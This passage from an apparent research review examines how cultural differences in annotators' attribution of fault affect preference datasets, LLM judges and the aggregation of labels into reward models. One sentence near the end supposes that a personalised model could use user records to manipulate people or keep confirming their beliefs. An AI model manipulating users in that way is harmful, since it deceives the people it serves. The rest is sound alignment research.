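An effect of this size can still matter. In DICES-990, the zones are the United States and India. If the two groups are equally large, a reduction of 7.6% means their average strictness differs by a little over half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen rater from the stricter country would then be stricter than one from the other about 66% of the time.

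Raters in India were probably the stricter group. Saakyan and colleagues also counted "culturally sensitive" items, which raters from only one of the map's four quadrants would probably call unsafe. DICES-990 had 130 of these, and Indian raters were the ones who objected in 107 cases.

Across most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive by this rule, but some of those must be due to chance. The rule requires only three raters per quadrant. If two quadrants have three raters each and opinion on an item is evenly divided in both, the rule would still flag the item about 22% of the time. Assigning raters to quadrants at random and counting again would show how many flagged items to expect by chance. With a stricter threshold, the share of flagged items fell to about 3%.

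Indian raters objected alone 107 times and Americans only 23, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But attribution is not the only possible explanation. "Yes" meant "unsafe" in this task, so a habit of saying yes would make a group look stricter. Some groups may also object to different things. In D3CODE, one culturally sensitive comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant objected to it, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. Respect for religion is enough to explain this, without any disagreement about what caused the comment.

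### Everyday requests in five countries

The same two value scales gave a very different result in a survey about ordinary chatbot answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for a catchy headline about a vacation in Miami, and chose between four answers to each. Three answers reflected different values, such as traditional, secular and balanced ones. The fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama model.

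People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred. But the five countries looked much alike, even though Inglehart and Welzel's scales capture large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. A cultural difference that is clear on a questionnaire can evidently almost disappear when people choose between chatbot answers, and the same could happen to differences in attribution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the requests were too mundane and apolitical to bring out the difference. That would fit the results for safety ratings, where much of the material was insulting or harmful.

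The comparison excludes every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, and the countries differed widely in how often people chose it. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The countries' apparent similarity is therefore based on less than half of the American choices but about two-thirds of the Indian ones.

People choosing at random would pick the Llama answer 25% of the time, so careless choices could lower a country's figure. But carelessness could explain the whole gap only if about 72% of the Indian choices were random, assuming none of the American ones were. Translation may have contributed, because half of the Indian participants read the answers in Hindi, translated from English. Llama's usual manner may also suit Americans better. A difference in how people assign fault is a less likely explanation, because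 the survey varied the values in the answers and did not focus on mistakes.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues also collected a preference dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, with at least 505 in each. Annotators chose the best of four responses, first to prewritten prompts and then to their own. Their instructions were to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company might want.

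All annotators received these instructions in English and needed some English to take part, even if they judged responses in Italian or Hindi. This probably made the national samples more educated and more alike.

The researchers also kept sensitive subjects, including health, politics, hate speech and misinformation, out of the prewritten prompts, though annotators could still raise them in their own. The prewritten prompts therefore left out many of the cases in which a bad answer, such as wrong advice about medicines, does real damage and people might want to blame someone.

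Llama generated all the responses, most of them with a prompt to represent diverse values. The annotators' instructions do not mention this prompt. An annotator who found a response preachy and concluded that the model is preachy would have made the same mistake as the readers at Duke who judged a student by an assigned essay.

The national samples also differ in age. In India, 74% of the annotators were under 35, compared with 42% in the United States. Zhang and colleagues provide a smaller, balanced sample for each country, but each one matches that country's own targets, so the share under 35 is still 67% in India and 40% in the United States. A comparison of Indian and American labels is therefore partly a comparison of younger and older annotators.

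### Age differences within two countries

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) found that age can matter a good deal to which model people prefer. It used HUMAINE, a project of the recruitment company Prolific in which 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then chose a winner or a tie on each of five questions, including ones about reasoning, style, and trust, ethics and safety.

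A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Young Americans therefore ranked this model more like young Britons did than like older Americans did.

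The analysis does not treat country as a separate factor, so it cannot show how much country matters compared with age. The two countries are also culturally close. If age has a similar effect in India, the younger Indian sample in Community Alignment could create an apparent difference between countries that is unrelated to attribution.

HUMAINE also suggests that ordinary conversations are a poor source of judgements about fault. Participants declared a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when comparing models on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models are about equally safe or open-ended chats rarely test safety, and they recommend scenarios written to test it.

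The researchers used an AI judge to describe the conversations, and it rated 92.6% of them as having achieved what the user wanted. Users who get what they want have no failure to blame on anyone, so even a very large set of such conversations may contain few cases like the missed flight.

### The same stories in India and Nigeria

People in different countries can agree well on a task that involves little judgment of fault. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) gave annotators in India and Nigeria the same 100 sets of three stories, some written by people and others by language models. For each set, the annotators chose which of two stories had a narrative closer to the third's.

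The two cohorts gave the same answer 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 100 sets, the true figure could be between about 78% and 91%. Agreement was lowest, at 73% to 76%, when the two candidate stories came from different models and neither model had written the third story. These cases often had no obvious answer. When one candidate came from the same model as the third story and a person wrote the other, the cohorts always agreed.

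It is unclear whether the 14% of disagreements were cultural, because each set received only two judgements, apparently one from each country. Two Indians might have disagreed as often as an Indian and a Nigerian. Because the annotators had detailed guidelines and were judging similarity, which has little to do with quality or blame, the task is most useful as a control, like the grammar pairs in a study of fault. If the same people also judged which story was better, or who was to blame for a bad one, a researcher could see whether agreement between the countries fell.

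### Written reasons worth reanalysing

None of these datasets records annotators' attributions beside their preferences. The nearest substitute is what annotators wrote in their own words.

| Dataset | People | Instructions behind the responses | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Keep to 50 words | One comment per conversation |
| DICES | Raters in the US and India | Not reported | From experts, for 350 conversations |
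| D3CODE | 4,309 in 21 countries | None, as people wrote the comments | None reported |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Be brief, or represent diverse values | For 44% of comparisons |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 in the US and UK | Default settings | None reported |
| Story comparisons | Cohorts in India and Nigeria | A writing prompt | None reported, only a rating of confidence |

Annotators apparently did not see the system prompt in any of these projects, so the datasets cannot show whether people in some countries make more allowance for the instructions a model was given. That is the difference the psychological studies give most reason to expect.

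*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website with more than 250,000 votes on chatbot answers. The site does not record who the voters are, which limits its use for comparing cultures despite its size.

Community Alignment is the dataset best suited to reanalysis. It has roughly 100,000 written reasons, each about a single choice, from five countries. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a researcher could compare their reactions to the same responses. One annotator, for example, preferred a response about children for its "measured advice", which describes the text without assigning blame. Coders would need to look for other kinds of reasons, such as that the model should have known better, the question was too vague, or the model would probably get the next one wrong too. Ideally, the coders would not know which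 country each reason came from.

Perhaps few of the reasons assign fault. If 1% did, there would be about 1,000, or 200 per country if they were evenly spread. The share blaming the model would then have a margin of error of up to about 7 points in each country. A sample of that size would be large enough to detect a difference between 80% and 60%, but far too small to detect one between 62% and 58%.

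Annotators also had to write their reasons in English so that auditors could check them, and a Brazilian who finds this hard may have written a simpler reason than the one they had in mind. The comparison least affected by language would be between Americans and Indians who worked in English, provided both groups judged the same responses. Because annotators knew someone would grade their reasons, they may also have written about qualities that sound respectable, such as clarity.

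PRISM's comments might mention fault more often, because participants were asked directly what was bad or missing. One participant complained that the chatbot had not asked any questions, even though "a conversation is a back and forth". But participants chose their own topics and no two people rated the same conversation, so if people in one region blamed the model more often, the models might have given them worse responses.

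In both datasets, people gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have cited a mistake to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

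## Language models as substitute annotators

A developer who needs a hundred thousand preference labels can collect them from a language model instead of from people. A model in this role, called a judge, can replace annotators altogether or sort the pairs of responses before people see them. The judge may have learned habits of causal attribution from the human-written text it was trained on. If so, its labels would carry those habits into the reward model.

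### From written criteria to a label

Judging a pair usually works like this:

1. The developer writes down what makes a response good.
2. A program puts these criteria, the user's request and the two responses into one prompt.
3. The judge returns "A" or "B", sometimes with a probability for each.
4. The program swaps the two responses and asks again, because judges often favour a position. If the answers conflict, it can record a tie.
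5. The developer trains the reward model on these labels as if they came from people.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) compares three models from 2026 as judges and includes the prompts. Judging response quality cost about three dollars per thousand judgements with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and about eight cents with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities.

The criteria can settle a question of fault before the judge reads the responses. Under one published prompt, for answers based on supplied documents, the judge must use only those documents, so a true statement they don't support counts as unsupported. The travel assistant's response A would then pass because it repeats the pasted paragraph, and response B would fail because it corrects that paragraph. A criterion such as "choose the more helpful response" leaves the question of fault to the judge.

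The judge's leanings count for more than any single annotator's because the same judge labels every pair. Suppose 62% of annotators would prefer B and the judge leans the same way. If it always returns its more likely answer, it will choose B every time, and the reward model will learn a much larger difference in score than the annotators' votes would justify. A judge that returns probabilities could preserve the 62%, but only if its probabilities matched the share of people who agree. Liu and colleagues tested whether Jev's probabilities help to find its mistakes, not whether they match that share.

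### The same stories in Chinese and English

Studies disagree on whether a model's attributions depend on the language of the prompt. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave two models psychological tests in Chinese and English and found the same difference between the languages that psychologists had reported between Chinese and American people. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, used other models and stories and found almost no difference. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found a small difference. The table covers only the attribution task.

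| Study | Models and release dates | Stories | Chinese prompts compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4 (November 2023), ERNIE 3.5 (February 2024) | 12 | More situational |
| Sun and Wang | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5, Qwen3-30B (December 2024 to July 2025) | 30 | *d* = 0.02 overall |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024), ERNIE 4.5 (March 2025) | 1 | Individual causes lower (*d* = 0.23), collective causes higher (*d* = 0.34) |

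ERNIE comes from the Chinese company Baidu. In the original study, the models read about someone's behaviour and rated how far personality or the environment had caused it. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that each model answered 100 times in each language, starting afresh every time.

Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects in their study were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science, but those standards assume the spread found between people. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times, and they vary little. According to Sun and Wang, Lu and colleagues also set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. When the ratings vary so little, a tiny shift in them can produce a large *d*. Even at a temperature of 1, the *d* of 0.34 in the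 table is a difference of only 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

Lu and colleagues also added one sentence to the English prompts: "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers moved towards those the models gave in Chinese, though the published abstract calls these analyses exploratory. *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, an article from their business school, MIT Sloan, recommends such prompts to companies that want to understand Chinese customers. A model judge given this instruction reproduces what its training text associates with Chinese people, and nobody has compared its output with how Chinese annotators explain a model's mistakes.

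The language of a prompt is also a poor guide to the user's culture. MIT Sloan's press release *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) points out that many people in Singapore and Malaysia speak English, while most English training text comes from individualistic countries such as the United States.

### What the critics found

Sun and Wang object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models, used between 4 and 12 items per task, and did not release their test items or prompts. They therefore wrote 30 new stories with four statements each. Five of their eight models gave practically the same ratings in both languages. Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while GPT-4.1's and ERNIE's were about 0.18 points lower in Chinese.

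These figures are hard to interpret because some statements concerned the person's traits and others outside pressures, but the published table averages both kinds of statement together for each model. A model that moved from blaming the person to blaming the pressures could have the same average in both languages. Qwen may just have agreed more with all the statements in Chinese.

The instructions also made a difference harder to find. According to the design summary, the models answered as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, and the same instruction had made English answers resemble Chinese ones in the original study. Sun and Wang also ran a version without the role and report no significant difference between the two versions, but their tables come from the version with the role. Their sample prompt also tells the model to assume nothing about personality or environment beyond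 what the story states, and to answer "neutral" when the story gives too little detail. A model that follows these instructions has little room to show a habit of attribution. This is rather encouraging for developers, since a similar line in a judge's criteria might suppress such habits.

*Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish the critique, saying it did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions". Lu and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print. In January 2026, Lu and Zhang told Dolan that they expected similar patterns in other models but that readers should be cautious about generalising from two models.

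Hu and colleagues, who include Kaiping Peng of the original fish and murder studies, measured individual and collective causes separately. They gave language models a description of an employee who was always late and had them rate ten possible reasons. Only ERNIE's ratings of individual causes changed with the language, from 4.66 in Chinese to 4.84 in English, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 4.7. The task comes from research on how people blame groups, so a higher rating for "collective" causes may reflect blame for the company rather than an excuse for the employee.

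Other tests in the same study gave the opposite result. The models mentioned more objects in a picture when the prompt was in English, although attention to background is supposedly an East Asian habit. Changing the language therefore did not switch the models from one consistent way of thinking to another. It may still change attributions in some models, and a developer would have to measure how much for the particular model used as a judge.

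### Talent, effort, difficulty or luck

A judge could also explain the same outcome differently depending on who is involved. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested this with about 140,000 prompts in which someone succeeds or fails, for instance in a mathematics competition. Names and labels indicated the person's gender, nationality, race or religion. The model then chose one of four explanations, which for a success were months of practice, a natural gift, easy questions or luck. From the probabilities of these choices the researchers calculated

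*d* = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck).

This *d* is a difference between probabilities, not Cohen's *d*. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to effort, 0.2 to ability, 0.2 to difficulty and 0.1 to luck scores 0.4. A high score means credit for a success and blame for a failure.

The three models were Aya Expanse 8B (October 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose exact version and date are not given. When one person appeared alone, Aya mostly chose difficulty and luck, while the other two favoured effort. The models often explained the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people by internal causes. Raj and colleagues conclude that the models favour dominant groups. Some of their results don't fit this conclusion, since the French and Germans are hardly marginalised, and the models also explained White men's successes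 mostly by external causes.

The score does not distinguish effort from ability. Both are internal causes, but in Weiner's scheme people can control only their effort. "She did not practise" therefore blames a student more than "she struggled with the concepts", though both raise the score equally.

A model's size may also affect its attributions. In an appendix to *Talent or Luck?*, attributions by Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters shifted from external towards internal causes as size increased. The models came from three different 2024 releases, so they differed in more than size. If the pattern holds for judges, a developer who replaces a small judge with a large one might cause more blame to fall on the model being judged, even if the criteria stay the same.

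The models' choices also changed when the prompt quoted someone else's explanation, especially of a failure. A judge normally reads the whole conversation, so it may excuse the assistant more readily if the stranded traveller wrote "my fault, that page was two years old" than if the traveller called the assistant careless. This is an inference, because Raj and colleagues asked the models only about people's successes and failures.

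### Agreeing on the verdict but not the motive

No study appears to have compared a model judge's attributions with those of people from several countries. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) comes closest, but it does not break people down by country. Two human samples, of 125 and 742 people, had read about a doctor who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. Wu and Dreher gave the same case to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, which were released between May 2024 and August 2025. The table shows how much the models and the smaller human sample changed their ratings, on a six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud rather than kept silent.

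| Rating of the doctor | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated a doctor who spoke up more favorably. But people suspected more hostility and saw no stronger wish to help, while every model inferred a stronger wish to help. In four of the five models, suspected hostility was also less closely linked to ratings of the doctor's character than in people.

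Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often its labels match people's. In Liu and colleagues' tests across 47 language varieties, the three judges chose the response with the higher human rating 72% to 75% of the time. Matching labels don't show whether the judge and the people made the same causal attribution, so they could still disagree on cases where the label depends on that attribution.

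Describing a respondent in the prompt also did not make the models' ratings much more varied. Wu and Dreher prompted the models with descriptions of invented people who differed in age, gender and student status, and an age difference of nearly 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points. A developer who tries to imitate a diverse panel this way may get nearly the same ratings from every simulated annotator.

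Older evidence suggests that a language model used as an annotator might resemble people in WEIRD societies. *Which humans?* (2023) found that the models of the time, now long out of date, answered cognitive tests most like people in those societies, and that the similarity fell steeply with cultural distance from them (*r* = −0.70).

### When the language of a comparison changes

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) directly measured how language affects preference labels. A model translated 419 pairs of responses, each with a known better one, into Chinese and into a mix of Chinese and English. The judges were GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from 2025, and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, in use by June 2026. Depending on the judge and the language version, 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts differed from those on the English pairs.

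All four judges were most accurate in English. Switching from English to Chinese changed about 10% of GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. The translations may have altered some mistakes in the responses, but excluding 19 suspicious items changed the results little. When the judges compared a good English response with its own Chinese translation, they mostly declared a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they showed no general preference for English.

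Much of the change in verdicts after translation looks like instability rather than culture. Swapping the order of the two responses, with everything in English, changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, while translating them into Chinese changed 14.2%. For DeepSeek, the figures were 9.3% and 11.1%. Many pairs were apparently so close for these judges that almost any change could alter the verdict.

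Newer model judges can be more consistent across languages, at least when there is a right answer. Liu and colleagues asked models to judge whether answers to exam questions were correct. GPT-6.1's verdicts in 22 other languages matched its English verdicts 97.8% of the time. Jev's matched 93.4% of the time, but only 77.5% in Yoruba, and in less widely documented languages it mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. Translating only the instructions barely changed how often Jev's preferences matched people's (67.4% with English instructions, 67.0% with translated ones). Individual labels may still have changed, because shifts toward and away from people's preferences cancel out in the average.

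None of these pairs was chosen to make the preferred response depend on who is at fault, and an experiment on advice shows why that case needs its own test. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, assessed a friend's message for signs of depression. Its rating of the depression was only 1.5 points higher in English than in Chinese, but its likelihood of recommending a therapist was 9 points higher. A judge might similarly divide the fault for the missed flight in almost the same way in both languages and still choose different responses.

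Translation problems also affect models. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared how seven models rated people and AI. For two qualities, productivity and emotional perceptiveness, a clear gap between the ratings of people and AI appeared only in English. These were also the two qualities whose meaning had shifted in the Chinese wording, for example from output towards efficiency.

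Testing a judge on the visa pairs would cost little. At the price Liu and colleagues recorded, GPT-6.1 could make 6,800 different comparisons for about $20.

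## Combining labels from annotators who judge fault differently

A developer who trains a single reward model pools the labels from every country. In the visa case, some annotators think the assistant should have questioned the old paragraph, and others think it did its job. How the developer combines their labels can determine which answer the model learns to give.

### Pooling the votes

In the invented example, 80% of annotators in one country and 40% in another prefer response B, which contradicts the pasted paragraph. The first country is strict, meaning its annotators put more of the fault on the model, and the second is lenient. A reward model trained only on the strict country's labels would score B 1.39 higher than A, and one trained only on the lenient country's labels would score B 0.41 lower than A.

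If a share *w* of the labels comes from the strict country, the share of all labels that favour B is 0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*). This falls below half when *w* is below a quarter.

| Labels from the strict country | Labels that favour B | B's score minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |

If a developer recruits equally from both countries, the reward model scores B higher than A. If only a tenth of the annotators come from the strict country, it scores A higher, even though no annotator's judgment has changed.

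If 62% of annotators in one country and 58% in the other prefer B, B stays ahead whatever the mix of labels, with a lead in score between 0.32 and 0.49. With the same four-point difference at 52% and 48%, the preference reverses when the strict country supplies less than half of the labels. The mix of annotators recruited can therefore change the result only when the groups differ a lot or annotators are almost evenly divided.

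Later training can magnify a narrow lead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of nearly equal size that prefer different responses. If training simply maximises the score, the model always gives the response that the slightly larger group prefers, so a tiny shift in group sizes can switch it entirely to the other response. Developers usually soften this effect by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. If the model starts out giving A and B equally often and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, a lead of 0.41 raises B's share to 98%. A pool that is 26% strict would raise it only to 54%.

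Differences between groups of annotators can carry over into the models trained on their ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. They trained seven language models separately on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic responses than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The differences were only 3 to 5 percentage points when another language model scored the responses.

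Nobody has trained models on labels from annotators who differ in how they assign fault, so we can only infer what a model would learn from the visa labels. A win for B might teach the model to challenge outdated documents, or just to write more, since B is longer than A. A win for A might teach it to defer to documents, including wrong ones. If strict annotators also like answers that apologise, the model might learn to accept blame for its users' mistakes. A developer could check some of this by giving the trained model up-to-date documents and seeing whether it challenges those too.

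### Borda count and what comparisons hide

A reward model's input includes the prompt and the response, but usually not who labelled them or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Examples include an annotator's view of who was at fault and a system prompt shown to annotators but left out of the reward model's input.

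They proved that, given enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average success against the others. With two responses, the one most annotators prefer wins, but with three, a response that most annotators prefer to each of the others can still lose.

Suppose annotators also see response C, which refuses to answer and sends the traveller to the embassy. In this new example, 55% of annotators trust the user's document and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 45% distrust it and rank them B, C, A.

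| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out, A would have scored highest. The choice of responses to compare can therefore matter as much as the choice of annotators.

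Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand this also have a reason to lie. If the 55% pretended to prefer the refusal to B, B's average would fall to 45% and their favourite, A, would come first.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though this benefits them only a little and greatly harms the students who need the grant.

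Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large such losses can be. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit users could have received to the average benefit they do receive. They assume each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with a number β that sets how reliably choices follow preferences.

Suppose β is 4, and 17% of travellers will miss an important flight without response B, which has a value of 1 for them. The other 83% slightly prefer A, which has a value of 0.1 for them. Each group gets nothing from the other response. The travellers who need B choose it 98% of the time, and the rest choose A 60% of the time. The labels then split evenly, even though B's average benefit (0.17) is about twice A's (0.083).

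If each person gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.07 when β is 4. The limit rises with β because people whose choices are very reliable give the same label whether their preference is weak or strong.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a response, or a random mix of responses, that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the example with the refusal, it would choose A, which beats both B and C. The distortion of standard RLHF can be about twice as large when β is high, and far larger when the developer also keeps the model close to its starting point. These are worst cases, so ordinary data may cause much smaller losses.

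### Other rules for the visa pair

The next table uses the strict and lenient countries again, where 80% and 40% of annotators, respectively, prefer B. In this example, both countries have the same number of users, and each country's users have the same split of preferences as its annotators. A user counts as satisfied if they get the response they prefer.

| Rule | Who gets B | Satisfied, strict country | Satisfied, lenient country | Satisfied overall |
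|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | Everyone | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Responses in proportion to votes | A random 60% of users | 56% | 48% | 52% |
| Best result for the worst-off country | A random 50% of users | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One reward model per country | Everyone in the strict country | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Perfect personalisation | Everyone who prefers it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

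**Reweighting** changes the pooled model least. The developer counts some labels more heavily so that the pool matches the intended users. If strict annotators supply half of the labels but only a fifth of users live in the strict country, reweighting lowers B's share from 60% to 48%, and A wins. The developer has to decide whom the model should serve. Large weights also make the pool less informative. If a group supplies a tenth of the labels but should count for half, each of its labels counts nine times as much as anyone else's, and a pool of 10,000 labels is only about as informative as 3,600 equally weighted ones.

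Kim and colleagues aim for **proportional responses**, using a method that tries to give each response about as often as it is people's first choice. A small change in which annotators are recruited then causes only a small change in the model's behaviour. But whether a traveller gets the visa warning depends on chance, which is hard to defend when one answer is right.

**Helping the worst-off group** is the rule in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which takes it from egalitarian ideas in the theory of voting. The developer learns a separate score for each group, then trains one model to maximise the lowest group's expected score. *MPO* (2025) relates this to reweighting, because it is equivalent to using the weights least favourable to the model. In the visa case, the lenient country gains 10 points and the strict country loses 30, measured by satisfied users.

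The result is arbitrary if the developer uses raw scores, because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores within each country. If the developer sets A's score to zero in both countries, B scores 1.39 in one and −0.41 in the other, so the rule chooses A. If the developer sets B's score to zero instead, A scores −1.39 and 0.41, so the rule chooses B. Someone has to decide how to compare the two countries' scores before the rule can give a meaningful result.

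**Separate reward models** give each country the response that most of its annotators prefer. Each model learns from fewer labels, and 30% of users still get the response they like less. If 62% of annotators in one country and 58% in the other prefer B, both models favour B, so separating them has no benefit.

**Predicting the spread of labels** is the proposal of Siththaranjan and colleagues. One version of their reward model gives each response an average score, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that B beats A is then

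Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The visa pair alone cannot reveal the disagreement between the countries. An average lead of 1 with a combined spread of 4 predicts 60% for B, but so does a lead of 0.1 with a spread of 0.4. The model has to learn the spread from many related comparisons.

They tested this on data in which some labels were for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text could explain 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores for the two kinds of label separately, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The method detected the conflict without knowing which label was which. They also ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate of their score. On prompts designed to defeat safeguards, one version of this ranked a harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68%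 to 66%.

For the visa question, a pessimistic rule might favour a compromise that few annotators in either country hate, such as repeating the old visa rule with a warning about its age. However, a response that some people love can then lose to one that nobody minds. The developer also can't tell from the spread who disagrees or why.

**Personalisation** means learning what each user wants. Gârbacea, who argues for it, cites gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on one benchmark. But the developer needs a detailed record of each user, from which someone could infer their health or politics. The model could also use this information to manipulate people or keep confirming what they already believe. In the visa case, a traveller who hates being corrected would be the most likely to be told the old rule and miss the flight.

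### Reward models for particular countries

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada on the PRISM ratings. They started from a "global" reward model trained on general preference data. They filtered out labels that matched its predictions, to focus on what was distinctive about each country. They also gave less weight to labels that strongly contradicted its predictions, since these might be mistakes or extreme views.

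The two steps have opposite effects, as the visa case shows. Suppose the global model gives B a 60% chance of winning, and 60% of labels from the lenient country favour A. Simple filtering removes every label for B, so the country appears unanimous for A. Weighting alone counts each label for A as about two-thirds of a label, which turns the country's 60–40 preference for A into a tie.

The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted the preferences of participants who were not in its training data, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would give 50%.

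| Training | Older OpenAssistant model | Larger Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Global model only | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All labels from the country | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Filtering alone made both models worse than guessing, presumably because they learned an exaggerated version of each country. With the older model, the tuned combination did slightly better than using all the labels. The filter itself seems to help there, because a random selection of the same size gave worse results. With the larger model, no country-specific training improved the average by more than half a point.

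The evidence for individual countries is weak. The researchers included countries with more than 20 participants and set aside about 15% of participants for testing, so the smallest test groups may have had only three or four people. Some of the low accuracy is also unavoidable when people from the same country disagree. Even a perfect model of the lenient country would correctly predict only 60% of its labels on the visa pair.

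Oh and colleagues also compared the models' scores with answers to opinion surveys. Average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale. The average covers only four countries, chosen partly because the method had already worked well there, and Australia's score fell slightly.

Users also belong to several groups at once, such as Chileans, young people and frequent travellers, and there would soon be too little data to train a separate model for every combination. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead learn what each group prefers and blend the results for all the groups a user belongs to. The number of labels needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, though small groups still need a large pool.

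They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. From the ratings they simulated one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice would have been 1.08 times as good as what the method provided, 1.12 times as good as serving the coffees at random, and 1.28 times as good as Nash learning on the pooled data. Nash learning therefore served that group worse than random choice did.

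The researchers chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average. Grouping by country would help as much only if country predicted preferences about as well as these groups do. The researchers' theory gives the strongest guarantee when members of a group share a favourite, and a country split 60–40 is far from meeting that condition.

### When both answers are acceptable

A forced choice can make a disagreement look more serious than it is, because someone who narrowly prefers one response may also find the other acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 20 Malaysians to judge separately whether each response was acceptable. For each of 107 prompts on sensitive local topics, three participants judged three responses.

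One example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, but a method that keeps only the most popular answer will discard the other.

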